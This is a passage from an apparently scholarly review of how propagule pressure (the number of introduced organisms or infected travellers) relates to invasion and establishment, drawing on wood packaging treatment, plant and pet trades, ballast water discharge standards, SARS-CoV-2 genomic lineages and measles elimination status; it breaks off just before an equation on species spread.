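Halving arrivals prevents half of the invasions by rare species but only about an eighth of those by common species, so the total falls by a quarter. Brockerhoff, Liebhold and colleagues describe this pattern in their results in *Phytosanitary measures to reduce borer infestations of wood packaging materials*, with the smallest benefit for the most frequent arrivals. If imports double while the infestation rate halves, the number of arrivals stays the same.

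ISPM 15, the rule most trading countries adopted for treating wood packaging, seems to have had an effect of about this size. Haack and colleagues found that infestation of wood packaging entering the United States fell by 36 to 52%, depending on which countries and dates they compared. Only one of their four comparisons was statistically significant, even at a lenient 10% level. Some exporters had probably begun treating their wood before the rule took effect, which would hide part of the benefit.

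Leung, Springborn and colleagues (2014), in *Pathway-level risk analysis*, used the 52% figure to assess whether the rule was worth its cost. Assuming that propagule pressure grows in proportion to imports, they forecast 314 establishments of wood-boring insects in the United States by 2050 without the rule. The rule would prevent 105 of these, for a net benefit of $11.9 billion. They then assumed instead that propagule pressure grows at a constant rate chosen to fit the past century's establishments. The forecast dropped to 108 establishments, of which the rule would prevent 22, for a net loss.

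This choice had the largest effect of all the uncertainties they examined. It concerns whether another billion dollars of imports, the proxy, still brings as many insects as it used to. Historical data don't settle this, partly because of the long delays before people discover new species.

Frequent interceptions can even be a sign of low propagule pressure. *Gaps in Border Controls Are Related to Quarantine Alien Insect Invasions* compared 28 European countries and divided the volume of trade that required inspection by the number of insects intercepted. A high ratio suggests that inspectors miss many insects. The ratio correlated with the number of alien insects established (0.54) more strongly than trade volume alone did (0.36). The Netherlands and Britain had the most trade to inspect, but they intercepted many insects and had relatively few invasions.

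With only 28 countries, the difference between those two correlations could be due to chance. But the study's interpretation of interceptions is the opposite of Brockerhoff and colleagues'. A beetle species found more often than another at the same ports is probably arriving more often, whereas a country that intercepts more insects than another with the same trade may have better inspectors, who keep more insects out.

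### Popular plants and pets

Nursery catalogues provide a separate figure for each species, and some go back more than a century. In *A century of the ornamental plant trade and its impact on invasion success* (2007), Dehnen-Schmutz, Touza and colleagues sampled 534 alien species from nineteenth-century British catalogues and found that 27% had since been recorded growing outside cultivation. These species had been on sale more often than the rest.

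Pemberton and Liu (2009), in *Marketing time predicts naturalization of horticultural plants*, used the catalogues of a single Florida nursery from 1887 to 1930. Of the 1,903 alien species it sold, 15% became naturalized in the state. The nursery had sold the naturalized species for 14.8 years on average, and the others for 6.8 years. About 70% of the plants sold for 30 years or more naturalized.

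Years on sale could predict naturalization because more plants in more gardens release more seeds. But a nursery stops selling plants that die in its customers' gardens, so the plants it keeps selling tend to suit the climate. Suppose 40% of hardy species and 5% of tender species naturalize, regardless of how many plants are sold. If 80% of the long-sold species are hardy and only 20% of the short-sold ones are, 33% of the long-sold species and 12% of the short-sold ones naturalize. Years on sale would then be a good predictor of naturalization even though the number of plants had no effect.

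The Florida records suggest that some of this selection took place. Plants that the nursery introduced early were less likely to naturalize than those it introduced later, although the early plants had been in the state longer. Pemberton and Liu argue that this is because the nursery was inexperienced at first and offered many plants unsuited to Florida.

In *Invasiveness is linked to greater commercial success in the global pet trade*, Gippet and Bertelsmeier (2021) found that invasive species were strongly over-represented among 7,522 vertebrate species sold as pets. This could be because the trade had released them or because buyers preferred them. To separate these explanations, they studied pet ants, a trade too recent to have caused any invasions, and found that invasive species were over-represented there too. The best-selling ants tended to have large ranges and live in many habitats,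 traits also associated with invasiveness.

In ants, popularity is already linked to invasiveness, before the trade has had a chance to cause invasions. Some of the link in parrots or garden shrubs probably has the same origin, but we can't tell from the ants how much. Experiments in which researchers chose the number of founders are good evidence that numbers matter too. Popular species probably have two advantages, since people release more of them and each one is more likely to survive.

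A complete ban on selling a species removes both advantages. A limit that halves sales reduces only the number released, so officials who estimate its benefit from the raw correlation between sales and naturalization will overestimate it.

### European policy and uneven recording

Canelles, Pérez-Granados and colleagues (2025), in *Policies slow biological invasions in Europe, but legacies still matter*, tested whether national policies have reduced invasions in the European Union and Britain. They collected records of 6,667 established land species, 94% of them plants, in 28 countries. For each pair of countries, they counted the species recorded first in one and later in the other. For example, a species found in France in 1980 and Belgium in 1982 could have spread from France to Belgium but not the other way. They scored each country's policies on 58 criteria and added up the scores.

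Countries with more policies did not have detectably fewer alien species in total, or fewer new ones since 1995. A difference appeared only when the researchers accounted for the number of species that had arrived before 1995. Heavily invaded countries have more reason to adopt policies, which can hide the policies' benefit. For example, a country with 200 alien species in 1995 might adopt strict rules and gain 30 more, while a country with 50 does nothing and gains 15. The first gained twice as many species, but its total grew by only 15%, compared with 30% for the second.

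Allowing for past invasions is therefore sensible, but the evidence for a benefit is moderate. The effect was statistically significant ($p = 0.024$) in one of the three main analyses. It remained significant when the researchers moved the dividing year from 1995 to any year up to 2000, but not for later years, for which they had few records. They also lacked detailed dates for when each country implemented its policies, so they could not check whether invasions slowed afterwards. However, counting species may understate what the policies achieved. If a policy halves the arrivals of a very common species, that species will probably establish anyway, and the count will not change.

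Trade between two countries predicted more shared alien species in all three analyses. Canelles and colleagues note that trade is associated with both the number of individuals and the number of species introduced, and their models do not separate the two or track how arrivals add up over time. The strongest predictor of new invasions was the number of invasions before 1995. That number is a proxy for conditions that made a country easy to invade in the past and still do, such as busy trade routes, a mild climate or a central location.

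The number of alien species recorded in a country may also reflect how carefully people look for them. Haubrock, Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing factors underlying the reporting of established non-native species*, compared the number of alien species in European countries with national statistics on the economy, research, land use, and environment and culture. Simple models assumed that alien species were distributed across countries in the same way as each statistic, and they predicted most countries' numbers well, with a few outliers. Combinations of statistics that included research explained some of the largest shares of the differences between countries in both the number of species and how quickly people reported them.

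Rich countries tend to import more goods and employ more biologists, so imports could be correlated with the number of alien species recorded even if every country actually had the same number. Canelles and colleagues tried to correct for this with a measure of how completely each country has recorded its native species. The correction is reasonable but imperfect, because biologists can record a country's native orchids thoroughly and still overlook alien weeds around its container ports.

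## Ballast water limits and the risk of invasion

Ballast water rules limit how many living organisms a ship may discharge in each cubic metre of water. These limits are the main legal attempt to control propagule pressure by number. Most trade rules restrict only which species people may import or how exporters must treat their goods.

A ship without a full cargo pumps water into its tanks, usually in port, to stay stable, and pumps it out at its destination. The water contains whatever was living in the harbour. *Propagule Pressure and Invasion Risk in Ballast Water*, a 2011 study by the US National Research Council, estimates that commercial ships discharged about 196 million metric tons of ballast water in American waters each year. Biologists have found animals from more than 15 phyla in ballast tanks, including fish 30 cm long. One tank held 300 million cysts (dormant cells) of toxic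 algae.

Three discoveries in the 1980s made ballast water a political issue, according to the National Research Council's *Stemming the Tide* (1996): European zebra mussels in the Great Lakes, toxic Japanese algae in Australia and an American comb jelly in the Black Sea. Zebra mussels and the related quagga mussels block water pipes. The National Academies' *Assessing the Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Invasion Risk in Ballast Water* puts the cost of these two species at around $1 billion between 1989 and 2011. In 1990 the United States passed the first national law aimed specifically at invasive species in ballast water.

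### Exchanging ballast at sea

The first rules called for ships to replace their coastal ballast water with water from the open ocean. Coastal organisms discharged at sea are unlikely to survive, as are ocean organisms released in a port. Exchange flushes some organisms out of the tanks, and the change in salinity kills many of those left behind (Bailey 2019). Canada introduced voluntary exchange rules for the Great Lakes in 1989, and the United States made exchange mandatory there in 1993.

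The later international version, called D-1, requires a ship to exchange at least 95% of its ballast water by volume. A ship can also meet this standard by pumping three tank volumes of seawater through a full tank. If the water mixes perfectly, this leaves $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of the original water.

The National Research Council found that thorough exchange removes 88 to 99% of living coastal organisms on average. It works best on water from freshwater ports, because the salt in seawater kills freshwater animals, and worst on water from very salty ports. The number left also depends on the starting number. If a tank holds 20,000 coastal organisms per cubic metre, exchange leaves between 200 and 2,400 per cubic metre.

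Ballast water exchange also missed many tanks. According to the National Academies' *Policy Context for Regulating Live Organisms in Ballast Discharge*, the Coast Guard exempted ships that carried cargo and declared "No Ballast On Board". Their supposedly empty tanks still held some water and mud containing live animals and dormant eggs. When a ship took lake water into these tanks and discharged it at another port, some of the animals and eggs could escape. In 2002 the St. Lawrence Seaway authorities, who control the route into the lakes, required foreign ships to flush such tanks too.

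### The D-2 standard

In 2004 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a convention that replaces ballast water exchange with a limit on the organisms ships may discharge. Most ships meet this limit, called D-2, with onboard treatment systems. IMO's *Implementing the Ballast Water Management Convention* gives ships a final deadline of 8 September 2024 to comply. The limits for organisms depend on their smallest dimension. Hamworthy's *Ballast water performance standard D2* lists the limits for cholera bacteria and *E. coli*. The standard also covers intestinal enterococci, another group of bacteria found in sewage.

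| Organisms | Maximum in discharged water |
|---|---|
| 50 micrometres or more | Fewer than 10 viable organisms per cubic metre |
| 10 to less than 50 micrometres | Fewer than 10 viable organisms per millilitre |
| Toxigenic *Vibrio cholerae* (O1 and O139) | Less than 1 colony-forming unit per 100 millilitres, or per gram (wet weight) of zooplankton |
| *Escherichia coli* | Less than 250 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres |
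| Intestinal enterococci | Less than 100 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres |

A colony-forming unit is a cell or clump of cells that can grow into a visible colony. The microbe limits are meant to protect human health.

A ship that discharges 10,000 cubic metres may lawfully release almost 100,000 of the larger organisms and almost 100 billion of the smaller ones. The limit for smaller organisms is per millilitre, and there are a million millilitres in a cubic metre. The tank with 300 million toxic cysts might have met the limit for smaller organisms. If the cysts measured between 10 and 50 micrometres and were spread through 1,000 cubic metres of water, their concentration would have been only 0.3 per millilitre.

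The 100,000 larger organisms would belong to many species. If there were 50 species in equal numbers, each would have 2,000 individuals. If these mixed evenly into a harbour of one square kilometre with an average depth of 10 metres, there would be one per 5,000 cubic metres, or about two Olympic swimming pools. At that density, an animal that needs a mate would probably fail to establish unless currents or its own behaviour brought individuals together, but a water flea that reproduces alone would not have this problem.

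D-2 limits the concentration of organisms in the discharge, but establishment depends on the total number released and on their density in the harbour. The National Academies call this mismatch the central conceptual difficulty in turning research on establishment into a discharge standard. A ship with 50,000 cubic metres of ballast may release fifty times as many organisms as one with 1,000, and the limit does not change when more ships arrive. Many lawful discharges can therefore add up to a high risk even if each one is unlikely to establish a population.

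### Why the 2011 study could not derive a limit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Coast Guard asked the National Research Council how the concentration of organisms in ballast water relates to the probability of invasion. If this relationship were reliably known, officials could choose an acceptable risk and set the corresponding limit. The limits in use came mainly from expert opinion.

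The committee examined single-species and multi-species models. Some fit a curve to past outcomes, while others calculate the outcome from births, deaths and the chance that each individual founds a population. A single-species model can show how local conditions change the curve relating the number of organisms released to their chance of establishment. Kramer and Drake, for example, used laboratory data on the water flea *Daphnia magna* and simulated its establishment with and without predatory midge larvae. The predators made the curve S-shaped, so a small release was less likely to establish. A ballast water limit based on one harbour could therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

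A model of all the species in a tank would need a curve for each species and the number of each released. Nobody had those data, so researchers used historical totals. One analysis of the Great Lakes estimated 0.44 invasions per 1,000 ships, counting all alien species however they arrived. Another, which counted only animals introduced by ships, estimated 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 5.2. A third found no clear relation between shipping tonnage and new invaders. Across 17 American coastal ports, neither the number of ships with foreign ballast nor the volume discharged was strongly related to the number of invaders.

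The historical data behind these results are too poor to show that the number of organisms is unimportant. The invasion records cover many decades, but the ballast surveys cover only a few recent years and a few ports, and often only part of what was in the tanks. Zooplankton concentrations in one set of samples varied across eight orders of magnitude. The committee found no evidence that any proxy used so far was reliable.

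One popular method divides the number of past invasions by the estimated number of organisms released, then multiplies this rate by the number a new limit would allow. It assumes that a 90% cut in organisms prevents 90% of invasions, but in the earlier example with ten common species and 1,000 rare ones, such a cut prevented only 75%. With strong Allee effects, the same cut could prevent more than 90%.

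The committee was confident that a large reduction in propagule pressure would reduce invasions, other things being equal, but it could not reliably estimate the risk that remained under a particular limit. It recommended adopting a benchmark such as D-2 first and collecting better data afterwards. It asked for experiments lasting three to five years in large outdoor tanks, starting with species that need very few founders, such as fast-growing animals that reproduce without mating. It also wanted researchers to sample ships and search for new species in places such as San Francisco Bay, Chesapeake Bay and Tampa Bay for at least ten years.

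Unlike the committee, *Approaches to Setting Organism-Based Ballast Water Discharge Standards* considers experiments unsuitable for generating a limit. It favours the invasion rate per organism, but warns that this may underestimate invasions by species that reproduce asexually. The committee's approach seems better for those species, since an experiment can measure how few founders they need, but a result from a tank of water fleas would still have to be converted into a rule for a whole fleet. Wonham, Byers and colleagues (2013), who included four members of the committee, set out in *Modeling the relationship between propagule pressure and invasion risk* the questions that modellers would have to answer with both single-species models and models of a whole transport route before regulators could base a threshold on them.

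### What treatment has achieved

If a treatment system works, the number of organisms it leaves does not depend on how many were in the harbour. In the tank with 20,000 organisms per cubic metre, treatment that meets D-2 leaves fewer than 10 per cubic metre, while exchange leaves at least 200. In a tank that starts with 50 coastal organisms per cubic metre, the two methods give similar results.

Many systems do not perform this well in practice. Maritime Professional's *Vessel Ballast Water Management* describes a study of 228 ships between 2017 and 2023. Nearly all met the limits for microbes and for organisms smaller than 50 micrometres, but almost half of the samples exceeded the limit for larger organisms. Performance did not improve over the period.

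Ballast water that fails a test can still contain far fewer organisms than it did before treatment. Marine Link reports that untreated ballast from ships that stay within the Great Lakes can contain thousands of eggs or dormant stages per cubic metre. If treatment reduces 2,000 organisms per cubic metre to 20, the water still has twice the permitted number, but 99% of the organisms have been removed. The failure rate measures how often ships exceed the limit but not by how much, and the effect on propagule pressure depends on that amount.

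Canada proposed requiring ships bound for fresh water to both exchange and treat their ballast water. Treatment reduces the number of organisms, and exchange makes it more likely that any survivors are marine species that would die in a lake. If a treatment system breaks down, exchange still provides some protection.

It is harder to show that any of these measures has reduced invasions. Bailey attributes roughly 55 to 70% of an estimated 56 invasions recorded in the Great Lakes since 1959 to overseas ships, or about one invasion every two years. At that rate, four years without a discovery would occur by chance 14% of the time. Discoveries also lag behind arrivals. If the 2024 deadline had stopped every new invasion, and biologists take ten years on average to notice a new species, they would still have been finding species at 82% of the earlier rate two years later.

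The Great Lakes have had rules for longer, but the shipping trade there changed at about the same time as the rules. In the 1980s ships commonly arrived full of ballast and left full of grain. By the mid-1990s many arrived with steel or other cargo, and most carried pumpable ballast in less than 10% of their tanks. Maritime Professional calls ballast exchange a success in the lakes, but less ballast would probably have meant fewer introductions even without exchange, so a fall in invasions would not by itself show how much the rules had helped. The fishhook water flea was found in Lake Ontario in 1998, after exchange became mandatory, but many tanks were still exempt, so later discoveries like this do not show that exchange failed.

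### The rules in 2026

The Convention came into force in 2017, and the IMO has since reviewed how well it works. In April 2026 its Marine Environment Protection Committee approved amendments. According to Lloyd's Register's *MEPC 84 summary report*, ships will have to prove that their treatment systems are working, maintained and meeting D-2, instead of only showing that they installed an approved model. In *IMO MEPC 84*, DNV expected the committee to adopt the amendments at its next session and expected them to take effect around spring 2028. That session ran from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with ballast water on the agenda, according to China National Radio (央广网).

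The United States took part in the negotiations but has not joined the Convention. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballast Water Management to Combat Invasive Species* describes a 2012 Coast Guard rule that set initial limits based on the IMO's, with much stricter ones to follow if technology allowed. In 2018 Congress passed the Vessel Incidental Discharge Act to replace a mix of federal and state requirements with national standards. The EPA published those standards in October 2024, but ABS's *US EPA's Vessel Incidental Discharge Act (VIDA)* explains that they bind ships only once the Coast Guard completes its own rules on compliance and enforcement, which were due within two years. In August 2026 the American Waterways Operators, a trade group, was still waiting for those rules.

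Until those rules take effect, ships must follow the EPA's 2013 permit. The new standards will also require treatment systems on future ships built to operate within the Great Lakes, according to ECO Magazine's *US EPA Finalizes National Requirements to Control Release of Pollutants from Vessels*. These ships can carry established invaders between lakes, although they do not bring species from overseas.

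### The case for a stricter limit

A stricter limit would help most against species that pose a risk even when only a few thousand organisms are released, such as water fleas and others that can reproduce without mating. It would also offset some of the added risk from growing ship traffic. The damage from zebra and quagga mussels suggests that preventing even one such invasion could justify considerable expense.

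But a lower limit does little if the equipment fails. Suppose 99 ships each discharge 9 larger organisms per cubic metre, just under the limit, and one ship with a broken system discharges 2,000. If all carry the same amount of ballast, the one ship releases more than twice as many organisms as the other 99 together. Making the limit ten times stricter, so that the working systems discharge 0.9, cuts the total by 28%. Repairing the broken system cuts it by 69%. Almost half of samples exceed the existing limit, so better maintenance and enforcement, which the 2026 amendments concentrate on, would probably achieve more at first than a lower limit.

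Shipowners worry about the cost of ballast water limits. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Driving Practical Ballast Water Outcomes for Global Shipping* warns that treatment systems can become temporarily unavailable in difficult water and opposes extra burdens that bring no environmental benefit. In June 2026 the Coast Guard reopened the costs and benefits of its 2012 rule for comment, and PolicyRisk's *Coast Guard Reopens 2012 Ballast Water Rule Math* (2026) notes that fitting systems to existing ships was especially expensive. Owners would have to pay again if a stricter limit required replacing that equipment.

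Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a stricter limit. At the D-2 limit, they can expect to find ten larger organisms in one cubic metre of water. If the limit were a hundred times stricter, they would have to filter 100 cubic metres to expect the same number. A rule of "zero detectable" organisms, which some experts have proposed, has the same problem. An inspector who finds nothing in one cubic metre cannot rule out a concentration of 3 per cubic metre, because a sample that size would miss organisms at that density 5% of the time. A ship with 10,000 cubic metres of ballast water could therefore pass while releasing 30,000 organisms. These calculations assume that organisms are evenly mixed in the tank, which they often are not. IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, lists representative sampling and a worldwide shortage of experts among the main obstacles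 to checking compliance.

Regulators disagree on which organisms to count. HSToday's *U.S. Coast Guard Calls for Industry Proposals for BWMS Testing* explains that the traditional American test requires treatment to kill organisms, while the IMO's test requires only that they can no longer reproduce. The IMO's test is more relevant to establishment, since an animal that cannot reproduce cannot found a population. But it is easier to see whether an animal moves than to tell whether it can reproduce.

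Even if ballast water were perfectly clean, species could still arrive by other routes, especially as animals and algae growing on ships' hulls. In California's tidal waters, the National Research Council attributes only about 10% of more than 250 established alien species to ballast water alone, although it was a possible route for more than half. Clean ballast might therefore have prevented as few as a tenth of those invasions, but probably a much larger share in the Great Lakes, where at least 55% of the species established since 1959 came in ballast. Founders that arrive on hulls may also be more likely to establish, because adult mussels attached side by side can spawn together, while larvae pumped from a tank drift apart. ABS's *Brief* on the April 2026 meeting reports that governments agreed to develop a binding framework for hull fouling by 2029.

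## Repeated importations and lasting outbreaks in human epidemics

Inspectors can count the organisms in a ballast tank, but they seldom learn what happens to them after discharge. Researchers can often trace the outcome of human virus introductions by using viral genomes to identify infections that share a recent ancestor. Here, each infected person who arrives in a country is a founder, and a lasting chain of local transmission is an established population.

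A virus needs no mate, so one infected traveller can be enough to start an epidemic. But an outbreak leaves fewer people to infect as it spreads, so even a large one may end within months. In the model below, a chain of infections "takes hold" if it grows too large to die out by chance.

### When a few people cause most infections

Many infected people infect nobody, while a few infect dozens. *Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* describes a model of these differences that Lloyd-Smith and colleagues popularised in 2005. Each infected person has an expected number of onward infections, which varies between people around a mean of $R$, and the number they actually infect varies by chance around that expected number. The constant $k$ measures how similar the expected numbers are. When $k$ is close to 0, a few people cause most infections, and when it is very large,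 everyone has almost the same expected number.

Let $q$ be the probability that the chain from one infected person eventually dies out. If that person infects $Z$ others, all $Z$ of their chains must die out too, which has probability $q^Z$. Averaging over the possible values of $Z$ gives

$$q = \left(1+\frac{R(1-q)}{k}\right)^{-k}.$$

The value $q = 1$ always solves this equation, but the extinction probability is the smallest non-negative solution, as *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* explains. If $R$ is 1 or less, that solution is 1, so every chain dies out. If $R$ is above 1 and $k = 1$, the extinction probability is $1/R$, as in the simple birth-death formula for a single founder.

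Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, fitted this kind of model to the numbers of imported and local cases in each country early in the pandemic. With $R = 2.5$, they estimated $k$ to be about 0.1, which implies that roughly 10% of infected people caused 80% of onward infections.

With these values, $q$ is about 0.86, so a single importation dies out 86% of the time even though each case infects 2.5 people on average. If the chains are independent, ten importations all die out with probability $0.86^{10}$, or about 22%, so at least one causes a lasting outbreak 78% of the time. The table compares this with transmission that is more even across cases, keeping $R$ at 2.5.

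| Evenness of spread | Infected people who infect nobody | One importation takes hold | At least one of ten takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.1$ | 72% | 14% | 78% |
| $k = 1$ | 29% | 60% | 99.99% |
| Very large $k$ | 8% | 89% | almost 100% |

Uneven spread makes outbreaks rarer, but those that occur grow faster. When $k = 0.1$, only 28% of infected arrivals infect anyone, but those 28% infect an average of nine people each.

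Endo and colleagues' 95% interval for $k$ runs from 0.05 to 0.2, which would give ten importations a 54% to 94% chance of starting a lasting outbreak. The chains may not be independent. If all ten travellers are on the same coach tour and officials quarantine the whole group, the ten chains fail together, much as a flood can kill every insect released at one site.

### Counting introductions from genomes

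A virus can spread for some time before anyone notices it. Health workers in Nottingham, England, thought that the city's first SARS-CoV-2 case was a traveller returning from South Korea. *Retrospective screening of routine respiratory samples revealed undetected community transmission* reports that researchers later tested stored samples and found an earlier infection, from 21 February 2020, with a closely related virus.

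Du Plessis, McCrone and colleagues (2021), in *Establishment and lineage dynamics of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in the UK*, did this on a national scale. They built a family tree of 50,887 virus genomes, 26,181 of them from the UK, and used the rate at which mutations accumulate to date its branches. They then looked for groups of at least two UK genomes descended from a virus that had probably been outside the country. They called each group a UK transmission lineage and meant it to represent the local infections that followed one importation.

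They found 1,179 lineages (95% interval 1,143 to 1,286) from the first wave of early 2020. Of these, 72% contained fewer than ten genomes, and the eight largest contained more than a quarter of all the UK genomes. Superspreading probably contributed to this inequality, but so did timing, because a chain that starts early has longer to grow. If infections double every three days, a chain that starts two weeks before another will be about 25 times as large. All eight of the largest lineages appeared in the samples before the government announced a national lockdown on 23 March.

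Du Plessis and colleagues estimated when the viruses arrived by combining the genomes with a measure of importation based on the numbers of travellers and infections abroad. This measure resembles the proxies that ecologists build from trade and infestation rates. The measure peaked in mid-March, when infections were rising abroad and many people were still travelling. About 80% of the importations that led to a detected lineage occurred between 27 February and 30 March.

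The main sources also changed quickly. The earliest importations probably came from China and elsewhere in Asia, but over the whole period about a third of lineages came from Spain, 29% from France and 12% from Italy. Screening only travellers from China would therefore have missed most of the importations that started these lineages.

After the lockdown, small lineages disappeared sooner than large ones. By 1 June, more than 73% of the lineages had not appeared in any sample for over four weeks. Ecologists would expect this pattern, because small populations are the most likely to die out by chance. Sampling is also more likely to miss small lineages that still exist, although du Plessis and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for changes in the sampling rate.

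### Why the counts are lower bounds

Du Plessis and colleagues estimated that they had sequenced genomes for only 0.66% of UK infections up to 5 May 2020. If those were a random sample, a chain of 10 infections would have only a 0.2% chance of including the two genomes needed to count as a lineage. A chain of 100 would have a 14% chance, and a chain of 1,000 a 99% chance. Nearly all the chains that died out quickly would therefore be missing from the count.

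Separate introductions can also look like one. Suppose two travellers catch nearly identical viruses in the same foreign city and start separate chains of infection in England. Researchers can tell the chains apart only if they have genomes from abroad that fall between them on the family tree. If laboratories in that city sequence few infections, the two chains will probably look like a single English lineage.

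This seems to have happened with the Delta variant in 2021. McCrone, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Context-specific emergence and growth of the SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant*, counted at least 1,458 introductions to England. One branch of their phylogenetic tree, AY.4, contained 42,445 genomes and had probably entered the country many times. Contact tracers recorded that 61 people with sequenced AY.4 infections had travelled from India and 140 from elsewhere.

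The count misses too many failed importations to show what proportion take hold. Besides the 1,179 lineages, du Plessis and colleagues found 1,650 UK genomes that belonged to no lineage. The success rate is not 1,179 of 2,829, or 42%, because two sampled infections could count as a lineage without being a lasting outbreak, and most failed importations left no genome.

New Zealand's records are better for studying failed introductions, because the country had a large sample of genomes from infected people at its border. According to *Tracing the international arrivals of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variants*, most introductions of Omicron into the community infected nobody else. The BA.1 form entered the community only a few times, but one or two of those introductions led to large outbreaks.

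### Border closures against later variants

England's Omicron wave shows that closing borders late can achieve little. In *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023) identified at least 6,455 importations of BA.1. About 70% of these were each represented by only one genome in the English sample. The 399 lineages that arrived before 15 December 2021 made up about 6% of importations but caused around 80% of the BA.1 infections reported by the end of January.

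Britain restricted travel from southern Africa on 26 November. By then, six of the eight largest lineages had probably arrived. Three of those may have arrived before 15 November, when a South African laboratory noticed the first sign of a new variant. If so, any restriction imposed in response to that sign would have been too late to stop them.

Early importations of Omicron into England came mostly from South Africa, but by early December many came from other countries where it was spreading. When Britain announced its restrictions, only four countries had shared BA.1 genomes, so officials had little information about which other routes to close. Tsui and colleagues did not try to measure how many infections the restrictions prevented, so their results do not rule out an effect.

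Quarantine seems to have limited spread from individual travellers more than it limited the epidemic in the country as a whole. In April 2021, England began to require people arriving from India to quarantine in hotels. McCrone and colleagues found that the share of importations from India with detectable onward transmission fell from 37.7% in the three weeks before the change to 26.9% in the three weeks after. The share for other countries stayed at about 50%, which makes it more likely that quarantine caused the fall. But about 84% of the Delta genomes in England descended from viruses that had arrived before the quarantine began.

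The quarantine also had gaps. Some travellers were exempt, and until June passengers arriving at Heathrow from high-risk countries could mix with others before they reached their hotels.

The superspreading model helps explain why border measures delay an epidemic more often than they prevent it. With $R = 2.5$ and $k = 0.1$, a closure that stops 99% of 1,000 importations leaves ten, which together still have a 78% chance of starting a lasting outbreak. Importations may also return quickly to their earlier level if the epidemic abroad keeps growing. If infections there double every four days, this takes only about 13 days after a 90% cut in travel.

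Reducing local transmission makes every importation, including those that border officials miss, less likely to start a lasting outbreak. If $R$ falls from 2.5 to 1.2, the chance that at least one of ten importations starts one drops from 78% to 28%. With 100 importations, the chance at $R = 1.2$ is still 96%. If $R$ falls below 1, no number of importations can start a lasting outbreak. A border closure can prevent an epidemic if it begins while importations are few and stops nearly all of them. A closure that only delays the epidemic is still valuable if the country uses the time to vaccinate people or prepare hospitals.

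### Measles in North America

Health officials have to decide whether measles has established in a country or is only being repeatedly imported. The Pan American Health Organization considers measles endemic if virus of the same genotype and lineage circulates without interruption for at least 12 months in a particular area (*Update on the review of measles elimination status*, 2026). A country that has eliminated measles can therefore still have outbreaks every year, as long as no chain of transmission lasts 12 months.

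Health departments trace contacts to find out where each patient caught the virus, and laboratories compare the viruses' genes. PAHO (2025) lists six of Argentina's 34 cases in the first 24 weeks of 2025 as imported, 24 as linked to imported cases and four as still under investigation. Two of the imported cases came from Russia and carried genotype B3, while one from Thailand carried D8. These were clearly separate introductions, though they reached Argentina within months of each other.

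The United States was harder to judge. It had eliminated measles by 2000 and later averaged about 180 cases a year, mainly because of importations, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026). A large outbreak began in West Texas in January 2025 and seemed to end in July. By then people in Utah were falling ill, and officials there could not find out where the first patients had caught the virus. If it had come from Texas, the chain of transmission was continuing, whereas a new introduction by a traveller from abroad would restart the 12 months.

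In June 2026 the news organisation ProPublica published a comparison of more than 1,800 measles genomes from the United States and Canada. A virus collected in Utah that May differed from one collected at the start of the Texas outbreak at only 12 of nearly 16,000 positions. This is strong evidence that the two viruses were closely related, but it does not show how the virus reached Utah. It could have spread from state to state, or left the country and returned with a traveller. The same uncertainty arises with introduced birds when new arrivals keep joining the population.

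PAHO's expert commission met from 10 to 13 November 2026 and concluded that one measles lineage had circulated continuously for at least 12 months in each of three countries, the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. All three lost their elimination status on 17 November (Xinhua, *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status*, 2026). Canada had lost its status a year earlier, and the Americas as a whole lost theirs as a result. Bettelheim (2026), in *U.S. loses measles elimination status*, notes that experts rely on case tracking as well as genetic sequencing and can also consider vaccination rates and the quality of surveillance.

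The decision depends on how long a chain lasts, not on how many people it infects. By mid-July 2026, Guatemala had recorded 28,543 cases that year and Bolivia only 82 (PAHO, 2026). Yet Bolivia lost its status in November and Guatemala did not. Guatemala had reported only one case in 2025 (PAHO, 2026), so its outbreak was probably too recent to meet the 12-month rule.

By 12 November, the United States had confirmed 5,412 measles cases in 2026, only 18 of them in international visitors, according to Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026). The count of 18 understates importations because it leaves out residents who caught measles abroad, but importations could account for most of the cases only if the undercount were very large.

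Vaccination determines whether importations can cause lasting outbreaks. Suppose a person with measles would infect 15 others if nobody were immune. If 95% of people are immune, $R$ is 0.75, and each importation leads to four cases on average, including the first. Forty-five importations a year would then produce 180 cases, and halving the importations would halve the cases. If immunity falls to 92.4%, $R$ rises to 1.14, and some chains of infection can continue without further importations. Vaccination coverage among American kindergartners fell by about this much, from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26. But national coverage is only a rough guide to the risk, because the virus spreads mainly in communities where far fewer people are vaccinated.

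PAHO did not recommend travel restrictions in response to the outbreaks. It asked countries to vaccinate people, detect cases early and respond quickly, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026). Canada has since interrupted the chain of transmission that caused it to lose its measles-elimination status. To regain its own, the United States must submit a corrective plan and go at least 12 months without endemic transmission, though it can still have imported cases.

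## Whether propagule pressure also predicts spread and impact

An established population may be so large that further releases hardly affect how far the species spreads or how much damage it does. But new arrivals can start colonies in places the species has not reached, or bring genes that the existing population lacks.

### After the founders survive

In the birth-death model with $b = 1.2$ and $d = 1.0$, a population of 50 has only a 0.01% chance of dying out. Beyond that size, a larger release mainly provides a head start. The average population grows by a factor of $e^{0.2t}$ in $t$ years, so a release of 500 is ahead of a release of 50 by $\ln 10/0.2$, or about 11.5 years. After five years, the larger population would still be ten times the size of the smaller one, but the difference would disappear once both had filled their habitat.

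Releases in new places can have a longer effect. *The spread of non‐native species*, a 2025 review, cites average rates of spread for the house sparrow of 17 km a year in the United States and 28 km a year in Europe, and a range from 6 to over 100 km a year in Australia. If sparrows spread 17 km a year in every direction from one release, they occupy about 91,000 square kilometres after ten years. Ten releases far apart would cover ten times that area in the same period, while a single release would take about 32 years to cover it. The advantage shrinks as the separate ranges merge.

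The review describes spread with an equation that combines movement and reproduction:

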